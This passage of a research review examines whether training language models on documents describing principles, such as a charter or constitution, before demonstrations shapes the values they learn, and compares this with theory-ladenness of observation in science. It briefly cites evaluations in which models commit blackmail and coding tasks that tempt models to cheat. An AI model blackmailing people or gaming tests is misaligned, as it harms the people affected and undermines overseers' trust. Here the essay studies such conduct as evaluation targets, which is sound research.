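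Baines and colleagues describe the effect as a reversal in both directions, but the reversal was narrow for the profit documents. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the model given these documents chose profit only slightly more often than the charter (46% against 38%). The documents still had a large effect, since the model given unrelated text followed the charter 77% of the time after the same examples. They had much less effect in the smaller models.

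The documents can also be reasonably defended. Only 2% of the demonstrations conflicted, but only these revealed the dispatcher's motive, and all of them favoured profit. A good learner should pay attention to such evidence. By the odds calculation, a handful of examples would be enough to overturn a 9-to-1 preference. A developer would want a model to respond this way if the documents were mistaken and the demonstrations right.

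This defence doesn't apply to another of their experiments, in which 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The evidence for the two motives was balanced, so the demonstrations shouldn't have changed the odds set by the documents. But the documents lost most of their influence here too. Real post-training data probably resemble this mixture more than the purely ambiguous set, because they come from many sources and contain mistakes.

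### Knowing the principles without following them

The charter model with conflicting demonstrations could still recite and endorse the charter. Reminding a model of the charter by name during the test made no significant difference. Only putting the full rules into the prompt made models follow them more often.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal report from June 2026, describes a similar gap in a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained it on documents about Gemini's supposed traits, then on conversations that demonstrated them. Their early models could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. After they extensively revised the documents, midtraining on them improved scores on most of the safety tests, often adding to the benefit of the demonstrations, though the demonstrations were more dependable.

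Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between knowledge and behaviour. Models that recalled the constitution better also committed blackmail less often, even though the later fine-tuning was general. The findings are compatible if knowing a principle guides behaviour unless later training supplies a different motive. The models in Anthropic's comparison differed mainly in how many documents they had seen, while the two charter models had seen the same documents but different demonstrations. Anthropic's models also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

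### Rules that no demonstration covers

Developers want principles to carry over to cases they cannot demonstrate. To test whether this happens, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew out of the demonstrations but covered all seven in the documents. One of the omitted rules excludes crews that have already completed three runs that week, and the other breaks ties in favour of crews that have deferred more runs. This time every demonstration followed the charter, so the motive was clear.

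All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The figures for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but both models were still wrong about half the time or more. A developer who used documents to teach an assistant what to do with an empty data file, without demonstrating it, could expect similarly unreliable results.

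Part of the gain came from examples inside the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific assignment, and the rest only described the practice. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two rules with descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In another test, which used ambiguous demonstrations, they removed the worked examples for all the rules, and the smaller Gemma model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% after the usual documents and 22% after unrelated text. In the successful version, the model also saw many examples of the principles in use, so "principles first" doesn't quite describe it.

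Demonstrations can even make a model less likely to follow a rule that they leave out. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and measured the use of eight unusual rules in it. The documents described all eight, and the fine-tuning examples used four. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air applied the rules in problems designed to call for them.

| Fine-tuning examples | Four demonstrated rules | Four undemonstrated rules |
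|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 75% |
| 256 | 90% | 68% |
| 1,024 | 91% | 50% |

The smallest model's use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 48% to 9%. Presumably, after seeing a thousand programs without these rules, the model learned that programs don't contain them. The same could happen if a constitution covers ten values and the demonstrations show only five.

### What reinforcement learning leaves of the effect

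Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning to train models on the demonstrations. Commercial models also go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, and the evidence is mixed on whether the influence of earlier documents survives it.

At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already learned from constitution documents. After this training, those three were still ahead of the fourth on the blackmail-type scenarios, on questions about the constitution and in a broad audit. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents.

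Baines and colleagues took a finished Gemma 4 chat model, added the weight changes from training on charter documents, and rewarded it for correct assignments in ambiguous cases, so that the rewards favoured neither motive. Without written reasoning, the charter model followed the charter only 8 percentage points more often than a comparison model, and both preferred profit. The documents had made a much bigger difference with supervised fine-tuning.

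One possible reason is that the model had to find the rewarded answer itself, and comparing prices is easier than applying seven rules in the right order. When the model could reason in writing, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

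OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is the test closest to the training of a commercial reasoning model. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had written about well-behaved AI systems, about 340 million tokens, and another on as many documents about badly behaved systems. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

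| Type of test | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents | Good documents did best and bad documents worst, with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues found |
| Seven tests in conversation | Good and bad documents gave similar scores on five tests; each did better on one of the others |
| Tests with tools, such as coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat | No significant difference on average |

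In the conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high as the model trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about bad AI scored highest. Tice and colleagues got a similarly surprising result with their own documents about bad AI. OpenAI's researchers think that documents of either kind may make the subject more salient to the model and help it learn good behaviour during later training. If they are right, early documents can affect what a model learns later even if it doesn't adopt the values they describe.

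The negative result has clear limits. OpenAI tested one amount of one collection of documents at one point in training, and trained each version once. Its documents were stories about AI systems facing particular choices, whereas those used by Li and colleagues explained the principles of a spec. The OpenAI researchers did not check whether the models realized they were being tested. They say that other documents or an earlier stage of training might work better, and that they remain interested in the general approach.

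OpenAI's post-training contained no demonstrations of the values, which is the most important limit on what we can learn from it about teaching principles before demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that documents had little effect on their own but a large effect when combined with demonstrations. From their results, we would expect a weak effect in OpenAI's setup. Adding such demonstrations and then training the model just as heavily on mathematics and code would be a much harder test of their method.

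The success of any such method may also depend on details that researchers don't yet understand. The team at Google DeepMind spent many weeks on midtraining without a positive result, and often damaged the model's general abilities. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, showed that midtraining can influence which of several properties a model generalizes from later training data. But their method was sensitive to the training configuration, and a simpler method based on prompts worked at least as well. On the other hand, Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better midtraining methods than they have published.

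### The order that nobody has reversed

These studies compared models that had seen documents about principles with models that had not, or compared different documents. None of them gave a model the demonstrations first and the documents afterwards. The results show that the documents can change what a model learns, but not that the documents have to come first.

Some of the studies did vary where the documents came relative to general instruction tuning. Baines and colleagues moved them to after 90% of that stage, though still before the dispatching demonstrations. A reader discussing *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong argued that a model should learn its spec before it has any concept of itself, because it would then most easily take the spec as a description of what it is. A model that already had an identity might conclude that its developers wanted to see certain traits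 and act as if it had them.

The researchers replied that they normally train the base model on the documents, before it has learned that it is an assistant. But for the tests with the email agent, they used instruction-tuned models, because they wanted to know whether the method could improve finished models. The fall from 68% to 5% therefore shows that the documents can have a large effect even on a model that already has an assistant's identity. The worry about playing along might still apply to more capable models. Google DeepMind's researchers had the impression that starting from a pretrained model worked better, mainly because document training then couldn't damage conversational skills the model had already learned, but they did not test this separately.

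The earlier example of a network that classifies statements as honest by tone and by facts suggests what a reversed experiment might find. The two features are now "the charter favours this crew" and "this crew is cheapest", with weights *c* and *p* that start at 0. Documents train only *c*, and ambiguous demonstrations train both equally. Each stage lasts 58 units of time, as before.

| Order | *c* | *p* | Charter choices when the two conflict |
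|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, then demonstrations | 4.56 | 0.56 | 98% |
| Demonstrations, then documents | 4.19 | 2.36 | 86% |

When the documents come first, the charter already accounts for the demonstrations, so the network learns little about price. When they come last, the network has already given both features the same weight, and the documents raise only the charter's. The order makes a difference, but the documents have most of their effect in either position. This assumes that learning about the charter from documents strengthens the same weight that governs the model's choices. The model that recited the charter but chose the cheapest crew suggests that knowledge and choices are less closely connected in practice. If so, late documents might add knowledge without changing behaviour.

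Researchers could test whether the order matters with the materials Baines and colleagues have already made. They would train one group of models on the charter documents and then the ambiguous demonstrations, a second group on the same materials in the opposite order, and a third on both mixed together. All the models would finish with the same general conversations, so that neither the documents nor the demonstrations came last. If the second group followed the charter about as often as the first, a developer who found a flaw in a finished model's values could add the missing principles afterwards. If the second group followed the charter no more often than models trained without the documents, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the demonstrations and repeat the post-training.

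## How far the comparison with theory-laden observation in science holds

A model that had trained on documents about a charter learned from ambiguous demonstrations to follow the charter, while a model that had trained on documents about profit learned from the same demonstrations to maximize profit. Philosophers of science use the term "theory-ladenness of observation" for something similar in people, who can look at the same thing and observe something different depending on what they already believe. If this is true of learning in general, it might be a reason to expect learning order to matter in networks too.

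### What theory-ladenness claims

The idea that observation is theory-laden is a response to an older picture of science. In this picture, traditionally associated with Francis Bacon, scientists first collect observations free of any theory, then use them to choose between theories (Feser 2025, *Hanson on observation*).

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that observation in physics depends on theory. In his example, a visitor to a laboratory sees a piece of iron swing and a band of light move along a scale, while the physicist working there reports measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The physicist needs theories of electricity and of the instruments to infer the resistance from the light, so a visitor who lacks those theories can't make the same observation, however good their eyesight.

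In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson extended the claim from what observers report to what they see. Tycho Brahe believed that the sun moves around the earth, and Johannes Kepler believed the reverse. Hanson argued that if they watched the dawn together, they would in a sense not see the same thing. He thought it "too easy" to say that such people make the same observations and only use them differently.

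Thomas Kuhn applied the idea to whole scientific communities in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists train within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model problems, and Kuhn held that what they see depends partly on that training. He drew on a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, at first very briefly and then for increasing lengths of time. Some of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At first, people confidently named these as ordinary cards. With longer exposures they began to hesitate, and eventually most saw what was wrong. Even at forty times the exposure needed for ordinary cards, people misidentified more than 10% of the altered ones. But once they had recognized two or three altered cards, they had little trouble with the rest.

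The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* separates three claims in this debate. One is that theory affects what people perceive, as the playing-card experiment suggests.

Another claim about theory-laden observation is that theory determines what observation words mean. In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, Churchland (1988) imagines a community that believes heat is a fluid called caloric. When its members touch a simmering kettle, they report a high caloric pressure. They may have the same sensation as anyone else, but their report contains a false theory.

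The remaining claim is that theory directs attention. *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation and the Theory-Ladenness of the Rest* (Brewer and Lambert, 2001) gives the example of James Christy, who in 1978 noticed a fuzzy patch on photographs of Pluto. He went back to older photographs, many of which he had already examined carefully, and found that the patch, which was Pluto's moon Charon, moved in a regular way.

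### How far beliefs reach into perception

The best-known objection to the first claim uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look different in length. They still look different to people who have measured them and believe they are equal. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) concluded that perception relies on some built-in assumptions, for instance about how corners look in three dimensions, but has no access to most of what the person believes. Scientists with rival theories can therefore see the same experimental result, including one they don't like. Fodor claimed this neutrality only for how things look, not for what people conclude from it.

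Churchland answered that an assumption doesn't become neutral just because everyone shares it. He also argued that learning changes perception slowly. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adjust within a week or so, and trained musicians hear structure in music that others miss. He said no one had ever claimed that simply adopting a belief changes perception at once.

In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, Fodor (1988) found neither example convincing. He argued that adapting to the lenses is a special case, because growing bodies constantly have to readjust the link between sight and movement, and that musicians may know more about what they hear without hearing it differently. But he conceded that "nobody knows what's going on in the diachronic case", meaning the effects of long training.

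McCauley and Henrich (2006) tried to fill this gap in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, partly with a claim about when visual experience affects perception. They used measurements from 17 societies. Adults in Evanston, Illinois, saw the two lines as equal when one was 19% longer than the other, while for San adults in the Kalahari the difference was only 1%. Most of the variation between societies was already present in children under twelve. They inferred that how strongly people see the illusion depends on their visual experience before the age of twenty and not on later experience.

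That would be a human counterpart to the critical periods in image classifiers, but the evidence is now in doubt. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. The illusion also occurs in animals and in people born blind who later gained sight. The older data are also inconsistent, since two forest-dwelling groups in India showed a stronger effect than English participants in tests from the early 1900s.

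Brewer and Lambert's middle position fits the psychological evidence better than either extreme. They conclude that theory strongly affects perception only when the evidence is ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge. For example, Galileo had discovered moons around Jupiter, and for 50 years after he first observed Saturn, astronomers typically drew Saturn with moons or handles, never with rings. Their telescopes showed too little detail to correct them. Expectation has much less influence when a needle points clearly to 10 on a dial. Brewer and Lambert also suspect that theory influences how scientists gather and interpret data more than what they see.

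### Why this is not yet a claim about order

All of these arguments are about what a person has learned, and have little to do with the order in which they learned it. Duhem's physicist needs to know about electricity and optics, but could have studied either first.

Some of the experiments clearly show that earlier learning affects how people interpret new information, but they don't test order, because the groups learned different things. In 1935, Robert Leeper showed people a clear picture of either an old woman or a young one, followed by a drawing that can be seen as either. Almost everyone saw the woman from the first picture. Brewer and Clark Chinn had participants read that dinosaurs were warm-blooded or that they were cold-blooded, and participants then found the same piece of data more believable if it agreed with what they had read. To test order, Brewer and Chinn would have had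 to give everyone the same passage, with half reading it before judging the data and half judging the data first, then reading the passage and judging again. The research on teaching models principles before demonstrations also lacks this kind of comparison.

### If Bohm's theory had come first

The historian and philosopher of physics James Cushing did make a claim about order, arguing in *Historical Contingency and Theory Selection in Science* (1992) that when several unrefuted theories fit the same observations, historical accident plays an essential part in which one scientists adopt. He did not think this was true of every choice of theory. His main example was the choice between the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, developed by Niels Bohr and others from the 1920s, and the theory David Bohm published in 1952.

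| | Copenhagen interpretation | Bohm's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Complete state of a system | The wave function, ψ | ψ and the positions of all the particles |
| Particles between measurements | Usually have no definite position | Always have a definite position and path |
| Measurement | Changes ψ suddenly and at random | Is an interaction like any other |
| Probability | A basic feature of nature | Due to ignorance of the exact positions |

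In Bohm's theory, the wave function guides the particles. For a single particle without spin,

velocity = (*ħ*/*m*) · Im(∇ψ/ψ),

where *m* is the particle's mass, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the slope of the wave function at the particle's position, and Im takes the imaginary part. If the possible positions start out with the standard quantum probabilities, |ψ|², this rule keeps them at |ψ|² from then on. The two theories therefore predict the same results for any measurement whose outcome appears in the position of something, such as a pointer.

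Loewer (1998), in *Copenhagen versus Bohmian Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, describes the alternative history that Cushing later worked out in a book. Louis de Broglie proposed an early version of Bohm's theory in 1927 but gave it up after Wolfgang Pauli objected. Many physicists also disliked the theory because it is non-local, meaning that an event in one place can instantly affect something far away. In 1964, John Bell proved that any theory with the right predictions must be non-local, but by then physicists had been learning the Copenhagen interpretation for decades. Cushing suggested that if de Broglie had been able to answer Pauli, and if Bell's theorem had appeared in the 1920s, physicists might have adopted de Broglie's theory, with its definite paths. They would then have had little reason to switch to Copenhagen.

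Physicists did eventually have both Bell's theorem and an answer to Pauli, so Cushing's alternative history mainly changes when physicists got them. In training terms, he described a lasting order effect.

*The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined by evidence* (Wallace, 2022) makes the main objection, which is that the two theories may not fit the evidence equally well. Most successful predictions of quantum mechanics, including how air scatters sunlight and makes the sky blue, depend on quantum field theory, and no one has successfully extended Bohm's theory to cover them. Physicists who had started with Bohm would eventually have run into this problem. A defender of Cushing could reply that they might have solved it if generations of them had worked on it since 1927, though there is no way to find out.

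Scientists can also have other reasons to change theories. Loewer thinks Bohm's theory is clearly better than Copenhagen, which never specifies what counts as a measurement. In *Whatever happened to Bohm?*, a review of Cushing's book, Squires asks how long physicists who started with Bohm would have taken to notice that they didn't need the particles' paths to predict any result. On either view, scientists could still replace the first theory with a rival that fits the same data.

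### Where networks resemble scientists

The comparison holds best for ambiguous evidence. The charter and profit documents largely determined which motive the ship-dispatching models learned from ambiguous demonstrations, but they mattered much less when a few demonstrations clearly favoured one motive. Brewer and Lambert found the same pattern in people, whose expectations have the most influence when the evidence is weak.

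Cushing's argument has a similar condition, since accidents of timing can have a lasting influence only if later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Likewise, in the linear networks that filled in missing numbers, early training had a lasting effect only when the later data were too few to determine a single solution.

The comparison holds more loosely for how networks represent what they learn. Features learned earlier can take up a larger share of a network's internal activity, much as a paradigm makes some aspects of a situation more prominent. But learning order was only one cause of the unequal shares, and a feature with a small share can still determine the output.

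### Where the comparison fails

Kuhn's scientists can keep a paradigm for a long time despite conflicting results. Brewer and Lambert list some of the ways, such as ignoring, rejecting, setting aside or reinterpreting the data. A network in training can't set an example aside. Every example changes its weights, and one that it gets badly wrong usually changes them more. That is how a few conflicting demonstrations could make the ship-dispatching model largely abandon its charter. The experiment with reliable and unreliable tags showed that models can learn to give some sources less weight, but the effect was small. Models in training respond to conflicting evidence more like the people in the playing-card experiment, who adjusted after two or three altered cards, than like a scientific community defending a paradigm.

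Grokking is a problem for any general argument from Cushing's example to networks. The memorized answers came first and fitted all the training data, but further training replaced them with a more efficient solution. Squires's question about the particle paths raises the same possibility for physics. If a learner tends to discard whatever it doesn't need, a solution that comes first has only a temporary advantage.

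A network also doesn't compare theories the way scientists do. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which observers detected by judging slight changes in a spark. About 100 scientists published over 300 papers on N-rays. The American physicist Robert Wood suspected that the effect came from expectation, and he visited Blondlot's laboratory and created a situation in which the two explanations predicted different results. He disturbed the apparatus so that it should no longer have produced N-rays, but the observers still reported seeing them. Scientists can also check an observation using theories that don't depend on the one in dispute, which Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests may restore objectivity. Gradient descent does neither. It only adjusts the weights to fit the examples it receives, so the developer has to supply a case in which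 the charter and the lowest price point to different crews.

### What the comparison adds

Theory-ladenness adds no evidence that learning order affects a model's values. The experiments with ambiguous demonstrations would be equally strong evidence if Hanson and Kuhn had been wrong about human observation, and gradient descent explains the results more directly.

Many philosophers have treated Bohm's theory and its rivals as equivalent because they make the same predictions for a standard set of experiments, but Wallace argues that they differ on something as ordinary as the colour of the sky. A developer could make the same mistake with honesty and convenience by testing a model only in situations where both motives lead to the same choice. The results would then not show whether the order of training had made a difference. Unlike Cushing, who could only imagine a different sequence of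 discoveries, developers can train one copy of a checkpoint in each order.
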